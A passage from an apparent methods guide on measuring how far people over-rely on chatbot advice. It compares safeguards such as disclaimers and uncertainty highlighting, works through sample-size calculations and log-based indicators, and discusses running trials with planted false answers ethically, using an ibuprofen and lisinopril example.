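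*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow advice from how well they tell good advice from bad. In an invented example, a safeguard makes people follow the chatbot less often, but also makes them slightly worse at telling its good advice from its bad. Among people who disagreed with the chatbot at first, those without the safeguard followed it 80% of the time when it was right and 75% when it was wrong. Those with the safeguard followed it half the time in both cases.

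The ratios leave out people who first say "I don't know". The designer should count these people separately and report how many of them adopt a false answer, since a good safeguard would leave them undecided until they had checked it.

### A comparison of three safeguards

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) used this approach to compare three safeguards. They recruited 400 people online, who answered two logic questions from the US law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After giving their own answer, people saw advice from GPT-4o and could revise. The researchers had made the advice wrong about half the time.

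A control group saw the plain advice. Another group saw it with a standing disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw doubtful words highlighted in red or pink, based on the model's token probabilities. The last group got an implicit answer, which gave an argument or calculation but left out the conclusion.

The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

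| | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and implicit answers made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice. With these safeguards, people also seemed to follow right advice less often, though that change was not significant. Only the disclaimer improved both rates. It was also the only safeguard to significantly improve the researchers' combined measure, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice (p = 0.04).

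This result is better than most for a general warning, but the evidence is weak. Nothing tested, including the disclaimer, significantly improved the combined measure for the jars. The researchers made 12 comparisons of this measure across the two tasks, so one result at p = 0.04 could easily be chance. The groups were also small, with about 175 disagreements each on the logic questions, so the trial could have missed real improvements.

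In the jar task, a safeguard put people off good advice as well as bad. When Bo and colleagues counted any move towards the advice as following it, implicit answers raised resistance to bad advice from 15% to 43% but cut the use of good advice from 91% to 67%. These answers left people to finish the sum themselves, and some apparently decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

Confidence was a poor guide to whether people had chosen well. On the logic questions, across all four groups, people's confidence rose more after they chose poorly about whether to follow the advice than after they chose well. Within individual groups, this difference was significant only with highlighting. Among people who followed the advice, those who saw the disclaimer gained less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right, as a designer would want.

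A designer who compares a new trial with these figures should check whom the researchers counted as resisting wrong advice. Bo and colleagues include people who stick to a different wrong answer of their own. Schemmer and colleagues count only people who were right at first.

### Work out how many people to recruit

Suppose people accept 80% of wrong answers without the warning, and the designer wants to be able to detect a fall to 70%. The usual standard is a 5% significance level, which limits false alarms, and 80% power, which means the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. If each person sees one wrong answer, then

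people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Detecting a fall of only 5 points would take almost four times as many people.

The trial also has to be large enough to show whether the safeguards make users reject right answers. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a 10-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers means users reject 5 more errors per 1,000 answers, but a 3-point fall in acceptance of right answers means they also reject about 28 more right ones. By the same formula, detecting a fall in acceptance of right answers from 93% to 90% requires about 1,350 right answers per group.

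Having 270 people per group judge five right answers each would be enough only if each person's judgements were independent. But someone who doubts one answer tends to doubt others, so the designer learns less from one person judging five answers than from five people judging one each. If the correlation between a person's judgements is 0.1, the designer should multiply the number of answers by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.4. That makes about 1,900 answers, or 380 people per group.

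Measuring relative self-reliance requires even more people, because it counts only those who were right at first. If 40% of participants are right at first, detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of them who keep their answer requires 290 such people per group, or about 725 participants per group in total (290 ÷ 0.4).

Before recruiting participants, the designer should write down which result will decide whether the safeguard works, and how large a drop in users' accuracy would be unacceptable when the chatbot is right. Otherwise it is too easy to judge the safeguard by whichever figure improved.

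### Measure behaviour in live use

A test in live use needs far more answers, because the designer can't choose which ones are wrong. If 5% are wrong, getting 290 wrong answers per group takes about 5,800 answers per group, and experts have to mark all 11,600 across both groups. The designer can save much of this work by starting with a kind of question the chatbot often gets wrong. In the invented log of errors, 20% of answers about combining medicines were wrong when the user hadn't mentioned age or illnesses. At that rate, 1,450 answers per group would be enough.

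The designer should assign the safeguard by user rather than by answer, so that nobody sees the warning one day and not the next. Some users will ask several such questions, so the true number of answers is somewhat higher than these figures.

Marking the chatbot's answers still doesn't show what users did with them. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in people's clicks, scrolling and typing. Their 77 participants ranked items for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised an article about sneezing and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted errors in the chatbot's answers and measured how much these affected people's work.

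In the travel task, the people who showed the most overreliance typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time, and left the text unedited. Those who showed the least pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text. They also tended to read the task before turning to the chatbot. In the ranking task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot went back to it for each item, while others read its answer once and finished the ranking on their own.

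These signs are too uncertain to use for judging individual users. One pattern came from only nine people, and Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model. They also say that a 15-minute limit, low motivation or unfamiliarity with the subject could produce the same behaviour. Someone may also paste a whole paragraph because they have already checked it.

The logs are more useful for comparing randomly assigned groups. If users shown a warning paste fewer unedited paragraphs than users not shown it, the warning has probably changed how they work. The designer can report that they copied less, but not that they checked more, because the logs don't record a call to a pharmacist. They also don't record whether someone takes an ibuprofen tablet, so copying would be almost useless as a measure for the painkiller question.

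For questions like that, the designer can ask users what they did. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend measuring the outcome of advice days or weeks later, when people have had time to act on it. Two days after the conversation, the designer could message users who have agreed to be contacted: "You asked about ibuprofen and lisinopril. What did you decide, and did you check with anyone?" Some won't reply, and careful users may be more likely to reply than others, so the designer should compare the two groups' reply rates as well as their answers.

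Reliance is harder to measure in long conversations, because a user may accept one claim, question another and change their mind later. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking these changes from turn to turn and measuring reliance on individual parts of an answer. For the painkiller question, the designer could record separately whether the user believes the combination is safe for them, how many days they plan to take it and whether they know who should avoid it.

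The live trial should last long enough for the warning to become familiar. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time. The designer could compare the groups in the first, fourth and twelfth weeks. Each of those weeks would need enough wrong answers for a separate comparison. If the warning lowers acceptance of wrong answers from 80% to 70% in the first week but only to 79% in the twelfth, people have probably stopped reading it.

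A model update halfway through the trial would affect both groups, so the comparison would remain fair, but results from before the update may not apply to the new model. If the warning proves clearly better, the designer should end the trial and give everyone the warning.

### Results that can mislead

Satisfaction scores are easy to collect but are a poor measure of reliance. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were more satisfied with a search tool based on a language model even when it led them to make less accurate decisions.

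Asking people how much they trust or rely on the chatbot is only a little better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI followed its advice more often, but their answers explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

A count of clicks on a check button includes people who checked and still missed the error. If 50 of 100 people click but only 15 find the error, the designer should report 15 out of 100.

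Combined scores can hide a trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 points. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, so the explanations did not help them catch errors. The trade-off is clearer in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), where explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance. The designer should always publish both ratios, along with users' overall accuracy at the chatbot's real error rate.

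### Show people false answers ethically

A trial with planted errors deceives people, at least briefly. If the designer announces that one of the six answers is false, people will hunt for it, and the trial will no longer measure ordinary behaviour. In a study approved by their university, Liu and colleagues used a consent statement that said the research was about how people interact with a language model and did not mention the planted errors.

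That seems acceptable for a quiz about surviving on the moon, but a false answer about medicines could hurt someone who remembers it later. The designer should ask an independent ethics board to review the trial, and can reduce the risk in several ways:

- Ask what an invented patient should do, so that people aren't making decisions about their own treatment.
- Use a general health questionnaire to exclude people who take any of the medicines in the trial, without revealing which question matters.
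- Tell people before they agree that the researchers will withhold some details until the end, and that they shouldn't use anything in the study as medical advice.
- Keep the session short, and show the correction before people can close the page.

The correction should repeat as little of the false claim as possible and explain the right answer. For the painkiller question, it could read:

> One answer you saw was false. We wrote it to test whether our warning helps people notice mistakes. Ibuprofen is not safe for everyone who takes lisinopril. Taking the two together can harm the kidneys, especially in people who are older or dehydrated, or who already have poor kidney function. If you take lisinopril, ask a pharmacist before using ibuprofen.

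The designer should then ask the painkiller question again. Anyone who still gets it wrong needs a clearer explanation before leaving. People who drop out halfway need the correction too, so the designer should collect everyone's contact details at the start. After learning about the deception, everyone should be able to withdraw their data without losing their payment.

The designer should never plant an error in live use, because real users may act on it. The chatbot will still make its own mistakes, and the experts who mark its answers will find some of them. When they find a dangerous one, the company should tell the user immediately, even if this spoils the measurement. The experts therefore have to mark answers about medicines within hours, because a correction may come too late for someone who has already taken ibuprofen for a week.
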